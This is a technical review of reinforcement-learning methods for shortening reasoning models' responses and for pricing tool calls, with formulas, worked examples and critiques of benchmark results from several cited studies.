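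The measurements weakly favor the printed formula. At steps 400 and 600, the runs with larger β wrote longer responses, as expected if the term rewards length. Until step 800, the run with β = 0.01 was also nearly identical to the collapsed run without the term. These are single runs, so the pattern may be chance.

Other rewards in the study also collapsed, though they treat wrong answers differently. The plain penalty *c* − 0.3 × ℓ/L gives longer wrong answers less reward, and it ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and it ended at 55.8%. Collapse therefore occurred whether longer wrong answers lost reward, apparently gained it, or did neither. All these rewards favor shorter correct answers, so that bonus is a plausible common cause.

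The frequency of one-sided groups supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model with 20% accuracy on a problem fails all 16 attempts in 2.8% of groups. A model that starts near 89% on MATH-500 probably gets every answer right in far more groups, if the training problems are similarly difficult. In each of those groups, training favors brevity at full strength, regardless of how wrong answers are treated.

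The comparison at different β also rests on very few seeds, and four of the five runs collapsed. If β made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that the one surviving run had β = 0. The wider count by Lee and colleagues is more persuasive. They report collapse in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and in one of the six without. But they seem to have counted GRPO-LEAD among the eight, although it applies no length term to wrong answers, and many of the methods also differ in other ways.

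Li and colleagues also saw training collapse when they used the Kimi k1.5 penalty, which lowers the reward for long wrong answers. They blame additive penalties that apply regardless of correctness, since these let a model raise its reward by shortening its answers without improving them. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues successfully shortened reasoning with the same formula, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether training collapses.

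### A bonus that adjusts itself

Lee and colleagues' remedy is ACOER, short for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. It rewards shortness only in correct answers and adjusts the size of that bonus during training. It measures length against a moving budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at each adjustment while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over 100 steps.

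After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction with almost no loss of accuracy. On OlympiadBench it matched its original accuracy with 46% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell more on the hardest MATH-500 problems than on average. On the easiest of the five levels, tokens fell by 79% and accuracy didn't change. On the hardest, tokens fell by 53% and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

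It isn't clear why ACOER worked. When every answer in a group is correct, the weight cancels, so lowering it can't reduce the pressure there. The printed formula for the bonus also fails for responses more than 20% over budget, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. That cutoff is only 2% above the average length of correct answers, so the training code must handle a large share of them some other way, which could affect the result. ACOER's scores also come from a single training run, in a study where two runs with different seeds scored 84.4% and 59.6%.

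### Diluted baselines and mismatched difficulty

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, find two faults in how group-based training handles a correct-only penalty. They start from a reward of 1 − γℓ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is the price per token. If *n* of the *G* responses are correct and the correct ones have an average length of *M*, the advantage of a correct response before any division is:

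(1 − n/G) − γ × (ℓ − (n/G) × M)

They argue that the formula should compare ℓ with *M*, the average length of correct responses, but compares it with only a fraction of *M*. They call this the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose 4 out of 16 responses are correct and average 4,000 tokens. The baseline is then 1,000 tokens, so a correct response of 3,000 tokens is penalized for being 2,000 tokens too long, even though it is shorter than the average correct response.

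The arithmetic is right, but the dilution doesn't add to the pressure for brevity among correct answers. It lowers the advantage of every correct response in the group by the same amount, so the gap between short and long ones stays the same. The incentive to be correct does shrink. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the average correct response in the example has an advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. This drop follows from the reward itself, which is only 0.6 for a correct answer of 4,000 tokens.

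Peng and colleagues' own experiment also fits poorly with the claim that dilution over-penalises correct answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with their full method and with each part removed:

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4,662 tokens, 85.0% | 12,158 tokens, 21.9% |
| Full method | 3,248 tokens, 86.2% | 9,616 tokens, 26.5% |
| Baseline diluted again | 3,973 tokens, 86.5% | 11,111 tokens, 25.4% |
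| Same price at every difficulty | 3,044 tokens, 86.3% | 8,992 tokens, 21.9% |

With the diluted baseline, responses were longer on both benchmarks, and accuracy barely changed. If dilution over-penalised length, the responses should have been shorter. In discussing this result, Peng and colleagues describe dilution as weakening the efficiency signal, the reverse of their earlier claim.

There is better evidence for the other fault, the mismatch between difficulty and penalty. A fixed penalty that suits easy problems discourages the long reasoning that hard ones need, as the accuracy curve in the second section showed. Peng and colleagues multiply the length part of the advantage by the share of correct responses, so a problem with 4 correct answers out of 16 gets a quarter of the full penalty. When they removed this adjustment, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. The test has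 30 questions, so the drop is between one and two questions per attempt.

A related bias affects the task reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that group-based training gives too little credit to correct answers on very hard prompts and too much on very easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. So on a very hard prompt, a length penalty competes with an accuracy signal that is already too weak.

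Mismatched difficulty can't fully explain the lost accuracy, though. Peng and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO and an ordinary linear penalty. Compared with penalty-free training under a similar algorithm, it scored 9 points lower on the easy GSM8K problems but less than 2 points lower on AIME 2025. A fixed penalty per token would, by itself, reduce accuracy more on the hard problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards would do more damage on easy problems, because they produce the most all-correct groups.

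### NVIDIA's case against the optimiser

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA put the blame elsewhere. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that accuracy falls because of poor optimisation and that the design of the penalty matters little. To make the point, they chose the crudest penalty available, a cutoff that gives zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. They then identified three problems in training and fixed each one. (DLER stands for "Doing Length Penalty Right".)

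They trace one problem to noise. Early in training, the cutoff ends many responses before they reach an answer, so rewards within a group vary more. The average variance was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes GRPO's advantages less reliable, and they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 prompts instead of the group's. With GRPO's division, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. With the batch's, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around 3 points higher at a similar length. (This experiment is better evidence than the accompanying proof, whose last step treats a quantity as growing with the variance when its formula makes it shrink.)

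Batch-wide division would also help with graded penalties, for a reason Liu and colleagues don't emphasise. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the division no longer inflates small reward differences within an all-correct group, and the weight again determines how strong the penalty is. Their cutoff avoids this problem because correct answers within the limit all earn the same reward.

Another problem comes from clipping, a safeguard that ignores a token's contribution once its probability has changed too much in an update. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which begin a new step or approach. Without updates from those tokens, the model settled too early on a narrow set of responses. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit on the change from 20% to 28%, which kept the responses more varied.

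The remaining problem is that many prompts provide no useful comparison, because all 16 responses get the same score. At the start, all 16 scored zero for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they exceeded the cutoff. Later, all 16 succeeded for about 40% of prompts. Liu and colleagues found that the model then settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of what the cutoff allowed. When they replaced both kinds of prompts with new ones until the batch was full, responses shortened quickly at first and then grew again to use the available space.

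With all three fixes, average response length across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 77% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 69% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both models became more accurate on every benchmark. The larger model's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024 and from 58.2% to 60.5% on OlympiadBench.

Those results show that a severe length limit needn't reduce accuracy below its starting level, but several measurements suggest that it still had a cost:

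- Li and colleagues tested the published 7-billion-parameter model themselves. It scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, against 52.4% for the original, and 35.6% on AIME 2025, against 39.4%. On two easier benchmarks it beat the original.
- The starting models had room to improve. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO without a length penalty raised the same 7-billion-parameter model from 52.4% to 57.1% on AIME 2024. Matching the starting score may therefore mean giving up a gain.
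- A stronger model, Nemotron-8B, lost 2.9 points on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues blame the quality of public training data. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down to 70%, to the original model, which left responses 46% shorter instead of 55%.

The 7-billion-parameter model also became less likely to find a solution in a given number of attempts. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the original model solved 83.3% of the problems at least once, and the shortened model solved 75.2%. The shortened model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. Liu and colleagues count this result as an advantage because running the 256 attempts in parallel took 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original's 16. But at the models' average lengths, the 256 short attempts use about 830,000 tokens and the 16 long ones about 210,000, so a developer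 who pays by the token would spend about four times as much with the shortened model.

### Where the two camps agree

Both camps found that standard GRPO loses accuracy when the reward favors brevity, and most of their remedies change how training compares the responses in a group. Arora and Zanette, like Peng and colleagues, drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Li and colleagues keep GRPO's division but discard groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. Each of these changes prevents the extreme case in which a tiny penalty weight produces full-strength pressure for brevity. ACOER, the exception, keeps the division and adjusts the reward instead.

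The two papers disagree about how much the penalty's formula matters after that. Li and colleagues multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length, and report that every additive penalty they tried instead lowered the task reward. With their formula, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, and its answers were more accurate and shorter than those from GRPO without a penalty. Liu and colleagues tried four penalties with their improved training and found that each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, with none better overall. Separating the two explanations would require training models with each penalty, with and without GRPO's division, using several seeds for each combination.

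Better optimisation doesn't eliminate the trade-off between length and accuracy. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA write that one "always exists", even under their recipe.

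## Budgets, schedules and constraints instead of a fixed price

Developers often know their computing budget better than they know what a correct answer is worth. A company may know that its processors can handle an average of 2,000 tokens per response, but not whether a token is worth 0.0001 or 0.0002 of a correct answer. Several training methods start from a budget and use it to determine the penalty per token. Others keep a length penalty but change when it applies or how fast it grows with length.

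### A price that follows a limit

In constrained optimisation, the developer asks for the highest accuracy at which the average response stays within a limit of B tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, enforce the limit with a multiplier, λ, which is a price that changes during training. A response of length L gets:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, (L − B)/B)

After each update, the training program compares the average length with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

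new λ = λ + η × (average length/B − 1)

Here η is a step size, and λ can't fall below zero. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a step size of 0.1, three updates might go as follows:

| Update | Average length | New multiplier | Reward for a correct answer of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2,600 | 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.94 |

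(The researchers used much smaller steps, between 0.001 and 0.01.) A correct answer within the limit scores 1 throughout. If the average stays below 2,000, the multiplier λ falls to zero and the model trains on accuracy alone. A ceiling on λ keeps a long correct answer from scoring less than a short wrong one.

Without the "max" in the reward, responses below the limit earn a bonus for being shorter still, and the multiplier falls too slowly to stop them from shrinking. With a step size of 0.002, a multiplier of 0.3 needs at least 150 updates to reach zero, however short the responses have become. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a model this way, its responses collapsed early into very short, degenerate text. The run recovered, which a run with a fixed penalty weight might not have done, but it finished with longer responses and slightly lower accuracy than the run with the "max".

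GRPO's division by the standard deviation still interferes with the multiplier λ. If every response in a group is correct and some exceed the limit, the size of λ cancels out, just as a fixed weight does. On easy problems, λ therefore mostly turns the penalty on or off rather than setting its strength. It is still an improvement on a small fixed weight, because it can reach exactly zero and because it puts no pressure on responses within the limit.

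With a constraint, the developer chooses a limit instead of a price, and the limit can also be wrong. Suppose half the problems have a difficulty of 200 and half have a difficulty of 4,000, on the accuracy curve from the second section. With a plain per-token penalty and perfect training, an average limit of 2,224 tokens leads to a price of 0.0001. Accuracy is the same as before, 98% on the easy problems and 60% on the hard ones, so nearly all the loss is still on the hard problems. If the mix changes so that nine problems in ten are hard, the same limit raises the price to about 0.00014, and accuracy on the hard problems drops to 45%.

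*LACONIC*'s results show the same unevenness. The starting model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Limit | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9%, 3,019 tokens | 38.8%, 8,140 tokens | 51.1%, 5,176 tokens |
| 2,000 | 85.6%, 1,556 tokens | 34.8%, 3,976 tokens | 50.3%, 2,462 tokens |
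| 1,500 | 84.4%, 1,353 tokens | 29.6%, 3,458 tokens | 48.3%, 2,119 tokens |
| 1,000 | 83.8%, 1,049 tokens | 28.1%, 2,665 tokens | 47.1%, 1,643 tokens |

At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the average barely changes, but AIME has already dropped four points. Liu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one global average may not suit every prompt. They also prove that the "max" lowers expected reward by at most B/L_max, where B is the limit and L_max is the longest response allowed. L_max was 4,000 tokens in their training, so the bound for a limit of 2,000 is a loss of 50 percentage points, which is too large to offer much reassurance.

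*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method and compared a moving multiplier with a constant one. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 75.5% accuracy and 19,553 tokens on four mathematics competitions. With a target of 12,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.0 point under the moving multiplier and 2.1 under the constant one. With a target of 8,000, it fell by 5.5 and 5.7 points, at almost identical lengths. Lowering the target from 12,000 to 8,000 therefore reduced accuracy by about four points, far more than the difference between the multipliers at either target.

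The model can also end up well below the limit. In a *LEASH* run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4,000 tokens, the multiplier on the length penalty peaked around step 150 and was near zero by step 450. The reward no longer favoured short responses by then, but responses on the training problems settled near 2,000 tokens. *LEASH* doesn't replace prompts whose responses all score the same, the step that restored length in NVIDIA's DLER runs. Removing the penalty doesn't bring back the lost length unless longer reasoning still earns more reward on some problems.

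A developer who knows the required accuracy but not the right length can constrain accuracy instead of length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises length while keeping performance above a threshold, and tightens the length budget only while the model meets that threshold. This guards against an unnoticed fall in average accuracy, but the average can still hide a collapse on the hardest problems. The threshold also doesn't protect explanations or anything else that the task reward doesn't measure.

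### Limits on each response

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward only by discarding everything after the first L tokens of a response before scoring it. The response gets a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears within that limit and 0 otherwise. Within the limit, a correct answer in 500 tokens gets the same reward as one in 1,900, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that the reward gives no further incentive to shorten responses that already fit.

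A token limit removes the incentive to give up on hard problems. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the accuracy curve gives 63% at a difficulty of 4,000, 39% at 8,000 and 18% at 20,000. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, accuracy at the same difficulties was 60%, 20% and zero. The limit doesn't reduce waste on easy problems, because a perfectly trained model would keep writing until it reached the cutoff.

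Hou and colleagues either imposed a limit of 2,000 tokens at once or lowered it in stages from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before | 2,000 at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
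| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Only the model without earlier reinforcement learning did not lose accuracy. DeepScaleR, which is that model after a long training run on mathematics, scores 65.7%, so the pruned model's 57.4% is well short of what it could have learned (although DeepScaleR trained on far more problems). The losses are also partly deliberate, because at each stage Hou and colleagues picked the shortest checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on two earlier AIME papers. They found that QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell sharply below a certain length.

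At test time, with room for 32,768 tokens, the models often exceeded the limit they had trained under. QwQ-32B, trained with a limit of 2,000 tokens, averaged 8,232 on AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning left the model's deep reasoning intact. But the long reasoning may have survived because training never affected it. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens, every attempt at it scores zero in training, and a group of identical scores gives GRPO no learning signal.

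They also counted phrases in the smallest model's solutions to MATH500. Per 1,000 tokens, expressions of hesitation became much rarer, self-checking phrases became slightly rarer, and calculation words became slightly more common. The solutions were about a third as long as before, so even at an unchanged rate, each would contain about a third as many self-checking phrases.

With a hard limit of 10,000 tokens, a correct answer that ends at token 9,999 earns full reward and one that needs two more tokens earns nothing. The French company Mistral used a more gradual penalty for its first reasoning model. In *Magistral* (2025), the penalty is zero until a response comes close to the limit, then rises linearly to 0.1 at the limit. If the rise began at 8,000 tokens, a response of 9,000 would lose 0.05. A correct, properly formatted answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.1, so the penalty can never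 put a wrong answer ahead of it. Mistral also skipped GRPO's division within each group, which would have magnified these small deductions. The penalty discourages responses that run close to the limit but does nothing to encourage shorter responses before then. Mistral even instructed the model to "Be as casual and as long as you want."

### Targets in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, leave the budget to the user. Each training prompt ends with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for the version they call L1-Exact is:

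reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − length|

With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.7 at either 1,000 or 3,000 tokens, so the formula penalizes a model for finishing early. A user who sets the target too high gets padding, which an ordinary length penalty doesn't cause. In *LACONIC*'s comparison, L1-Exact averaged 3,734 tokens on MATH, up from 3,019 for the model it started from, and its accuracy was three points lower. On AIME, where extra tokens would have been useful, it used about half as many as the original model.

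A second version, L1-Max, treats the target length as a maximum. It multiplies correctness by a factor that is 0.5 at the target, rises towards 1 for shorter responses and falls towards 0 for longer ones. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, and padding no longer increases the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1-Max matched a model trained with the same context length and no length control, while L1-Exact fell about one point behind. But L1-Max still reduces the reward for longer correct answers, even when they are within the user's budget.

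L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but long and short misses cancel out in that average, and a single response typically missed by closer to 18%. On other subjects the average was off by 20% to 40%. Smaller budgets also reduced the share of words devoted to self-correction and verification. Relative to length, these words were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512.

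The South Korean company Naver used both rewards to train a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it trained with the exact version for about 300 steps and the ceiling version for about 100, using five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. *E1* objects to absolute targets because whoever sets one has to know beforehand how hard the problem is, and it proposes that users choose a relative level of effort instead.

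### Penalties that wait for accuracy

Early in training, a model may need long attempts to discover methods that work. When Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, applied the Kimi k1.5 penalty from the first step of training on logic puzzles, responses quickly collapsed and accuracy became unstable. Their "lazy" penalty applies only under three conditions:

- The answer is correct.
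- The response is longer than the shortest correct response to the same prompt by more than a set tolerance, 200 tokens for the logic puzzles.
- The accuracy of the current batch is within a set margin, 5 percentage points for the puzzles, of the best so far.

If the correct responses to a puzzle have 1,000, 1,150, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, the length term is 0.5 for the two shortest, 0 for the 1,500-token response and −0.5 for the longest. The tolerance removes the pressure to trim a response that is already short, and the accuracy condition suspends the penalty when it seems to be doing harm. But as printed, the condition is also met at the first step, when the current accuracy is necessarily the best so far, so the penalty applies from the start. The condition detects sudden drops in accuracy but doesn't measure whether the model has finished learning.

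On puzzles with two to eight characters, Qwen2.5-7B reached these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 2,632 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty, added after ordinary training | 82% | 763 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 843 tokens |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 535 tokens |

The lazy penalty also cut the average length over the whole run by 40%, which reduced the compute needed for training. A penalty added afterwards can't reduce it. The 14-point gain didn't carry over to mathematics, where accuracy in three setups changed by between −0.1 and +1.7 points and final responses were 20% to 45% shorter.

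Yuan and colleagues' comparison may understate how well the rival methods work. In one of the mathematics setups, Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered MATH500 accuracy from 81.4% to 57.8%, far below the results Arora and Zanette reported themselves. The cause may again be GRPO's division, which Arora and Zanette had removed. Yuan and colleagues also describe their ThinkPrune baseline as a smooth cosine penalty, whereas the original ThinkPrune uses a cutoff.

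In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu, Cao and colleagues go further by starting with a bonus for length. They fit a straight line to recent training accuracy. While the line rises steeply enough, wrong answers earn reward for containing more tokens that a scoring function rates as significant. Once the line flattens, the bonus becomes a penalty that grows with every step. The schedule encourages exploration while it is useful, but the printed formula sets no upper limit on the penalty.

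The schedule achieved little by itself. On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% using 2,771 tokens after ordinary training, and 79.0% using 2,204 tokens with the schedule alone. A separate penalty on insignificant tokens gave 81.4% at 1,734 tokens, and the two together gave 82.2% at 894. The combination did best, but most of the gain seems to come from penalizing insignificant tokens rather than all tokens. Other methods, such as ACOER, adjust the penalty's weight continuously. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one by Su and Cardie that sets the weight from the model's current accuracy.

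### Penalties that fade as responses grow

The powered length penalty in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* gives a correct answer a reward of 1 + α/len^γ and a wrong answer zero. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 300 adds 0.031 to the reward. Shortening one from 10,000 tokens to 9,900 adds 0.0002, about 1/150 as much. The researchers trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these differences kept their relative sizes.

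They used only the easy GSM8K problems for training. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 89.2%, 226 tokens | 90.7%, 2,329 tokens | 48.7%, 9,721 tokens |
| Powered penalty | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens |

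Accuracy no longer falls on hard problems, at least on 30 AIME questions, but it now falls on easy ones. The error rate on GSM8K rose by about a third, from 7.4% to 9.9%, because the penalty is steepest on easy problems. The formula also treats any long response as evidence of a hard problem, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens for a simple sum receives almost no penalty per token, even though this is where it wastes the most tokens.

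### Multiplying accuracy by brevity

*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies correctness by a length factor, as L1-Max does, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. It sets the budget to the median length of the correct responses to the same prompt. This budget needs no tuning and is automatically looser on problems that take longer to solve.

The length factor is harsher than the description "correctness-first, length-second" suggests. If the correct responses have 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the budget is their median, 9,000. The two shorter responses earn 1.00 and 0.97, while the two longer ones earn zero, the same as a wrong answer, and GRPO makes them less likely. If only one response is correct, its own length is the median, so it isn't below the budget and also earns zero. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, a group of ten responses contains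 no correct answer in 35% of cases and exactly one in another 39%. By the printed formula, the model learns nothing from about three quarters of such groups, compared with 35% in ordinary training.

The measured losses were nevertheless small. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, the results were:

| Model | Before | After HMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8%, 23,065 tokens | 82.8%, 12,447 tokens |
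| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.2%, 16,863 tokens | 85.5%, 9,698 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 88.2%, 13,880 tokens | 88.1%, 11,187 tokens |

The result is valuable because these models are much larger than those in most studies of length penalties. But the training was very short, and Zheng and colleagues found the best balance after 16 to 24 steps. Longer runs might look worse, because the median falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never stops as it would with a fixed limit.

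ThinkPrune did badly in the same study, with its score dropping to 75.6% on the 9-billion-parameter model. But it had cut length by 64%, compared with HMPO's 46%, so a fair test would compare their scores at equal length.

### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

Four of these studies trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tested it on MATH problems:

| Method | Original model | After training |
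|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, in stages | 82.9%, 5,560 tokens | 83.2%, 1,938 tokens |
| LACONIC, limit of 1,500 | 82.9%, 5,340 tokens | 81.9%, 1,636 tokens |
| Powered penalty | 82.9%, 5,446 tokens | 85.1%, 3,606 tokens |
| Significance penalty with schedule | 63.2%, 3,913 tokens | 82.2%, 894 tokens |

The 19-point gain in the last row starts from a score 20 points lower than the other three studies report for the same model. The efficiency scores in that study imply a maximum response length of about 8,200 tokens, while the other three allowed more than 32,000. The original model probably hit the limit on many problems, so much of the gain may come from finishing within it. The training problems also differed: old competition questions for ThinkPrune, about 40,000 mixed problems for LACONIC, school-level word problems for the powered penalty, and MATH itself for the significance penalty.

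Comparisons within one study are safer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. LACONIC scored 50.3% at 2,462 tokens, ThinkPrune 49.7% at 2,819, Arora and Zanette's penalty 47.2% at 3,277, and L1-Max 45.4% at 2,231. GRPO with no length term scored 48.4% at 3,484 tokens, below the original model's 51.1%. The training cap of 4,000 tokens therefore caused some of the drop in score, and the differences between the methods are about as large as its effect.

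### Measuring difficulty

A method that is more lenient on hard problems needs a way to identify them. Liu, Cao and colleagues call accurate estimates of difficulty "a fundamental challenge". The powered penalty uses response length to measure difficulty, and HMPO uses the length of correct responses. Peng and colleagues use the share of correct responses, which seems more direct but is still a proxy and can fail in several ways.

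The success rate measured from a group of responses is noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, a group of 16 responses will commonly have a success rate anywhere from 25% to 75%, so a penalty proportional to that rate could triple the next time the problem comes up in training.

The success rate also depends on which model attempts the problem. Mistral's researchers wanted training problems of moderate difficulty, so they had an older model attempt each one 16 times and removed those it always failed or usually solved. They trained a stronger model on the rest, then used it to grade the whole collection again. *Magistral* explains that a single pass with the weaker model would probably have discarded many hard but solvable problems. Other problems looked impossible because the reference answer was wrong. The researchers removed those where most of the stronger model's responses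 agreed with one another but not with the reference. A penalty scaled to success rate would treat such a problem as extremely hard and let the model keep writing indefinitely.

If the difficulty estimate is updated during training, the penalty can adjust when it is too strong. When the model starts to fail a problem, the problem's estimated difficulty rises and the penalty falls. But this works only for failures that lower the task reward. A question with an easy numerical answer and a difficult explanation has a high success rate, so a penalty scaled to difficulty is strongest on the response that most needs the extra words.

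## Tool-use costs: when a charge per call teaches a model to avoid tools

Developers can penalize a model for using tools as well as for writing tokens. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for outside software to do something, such as search the web or run a Python program. The system that hosts the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before it continues. A call adds a fee and a delay, and it also makes later turns more expensive. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that the result stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again on every later turn.

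Many tool calls are unnecessary. Ye and colleagues collected 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require several tools, and used another model to classify the tool calls. It labeled 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

### When a call is worth its price

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each call costs 0.10. A call then raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points:

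| Success without a search | Success with a search | Expected reward without | Expected reward with | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 | Search |
| 85% | 93% | 0.85 | 0.83 | Answer directly |
| 5% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.02 | Answer directly |

On questions like those in the second row, a perfectly trained model gives up eight correct answers per hundred. The developer should want this trade-off if a search costs them a tenth of what a correct answer is worth. If a search costs one cent and a correct answer is worth a dollar, the developer should set the charge at 0.01, and the model would then search in all three cases.

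Some calls are useful only in combination. To find the birthplace of a film's director, a model may need one search for the director and another for the birthplace. Suppose it succeeds 20% of the time with no search, 22% with one and 80% with both. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search incurs a charge of 0.10, the average reward is 0.20 with no search, 0.12 with one and 0.60 with both. The best policy is to make both searches, but a model that rarely makes the second will learn to avoid the first.

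### The learning trap

Training judges a call by what it adds now, while the model may still be bad at using the tool. Suppose that an untrained model answers 30% of questions correctly on its own and 35% with a search, because it writes poor queries and misreads the results. With practice, searching would bring its success to 80%. At a price of 0.10, the expected rewards are:

| Stage | Answer directly | Search |
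|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 |
| After practice | 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

At first, searching gets less reward than answering directly, so each update makes searches rarer. The model would need to succeed 40% of the time when it searches for searching to be worth the charge, but it gets less and less practice. Once it searches in 1% of responses, only 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a search. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. The model still searches poorly, so even these few searches get less reward than direct answers.

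The charge in this example is too high only while the model is still learning to search. Once the model is skilled, a search adds 50 points of success for a charge worth 10. Without the charge, searching would have had a slight advantage from the start, and training would have reinforced it. A developer could therefore prevent the problem by teaching the model to use the tool first and adding the charge later. Removing the charge after the model has stopped searching would help much less, because training can't reinforce calls the model no longer makes.

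### OTC and the fewest calls that worked

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the model makes more calls. (OTC stands for "Optimal Tool Calls".) In the GRPO version, *n* is the lowest number of calls in any correct response to the question so far, and *m* is the number in the current response. A correct response earns:

sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is at least 1

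cos(πm / (2m + C)) if n is 0

Here C is the most calls the model may make, which was 4 in the search experiments. The formulas give these rewards:

| Calls in a correct response | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The reward multiplies a score for correctness by a score for making few tool calls, so a wrong answer earns zero however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores instead, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without finding the correct answer.

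Multiplication also changes when a tool call is worthwhile, because the call must now raise success by a large enough proportion. If *n* is 0, one search increases the expected reward when it raises success by more than about 15% of its current level. The search that lifts success from 5% to 12% now easily meets that threshold, while the one that lifts it from 85% to 93% still falls short. The beginner in the learning trap narrowly escapes, because its expected reward is 0.303 for searching and 0.300 for answering directly.

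The weakness is that *n* can reflect luck as well as skill. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses without searching is right about half the time. One correct guess sets *n* to zero for the rest of training. After that, a correct answer that uses a search earns 0.87, while a lucky guess earns 1.

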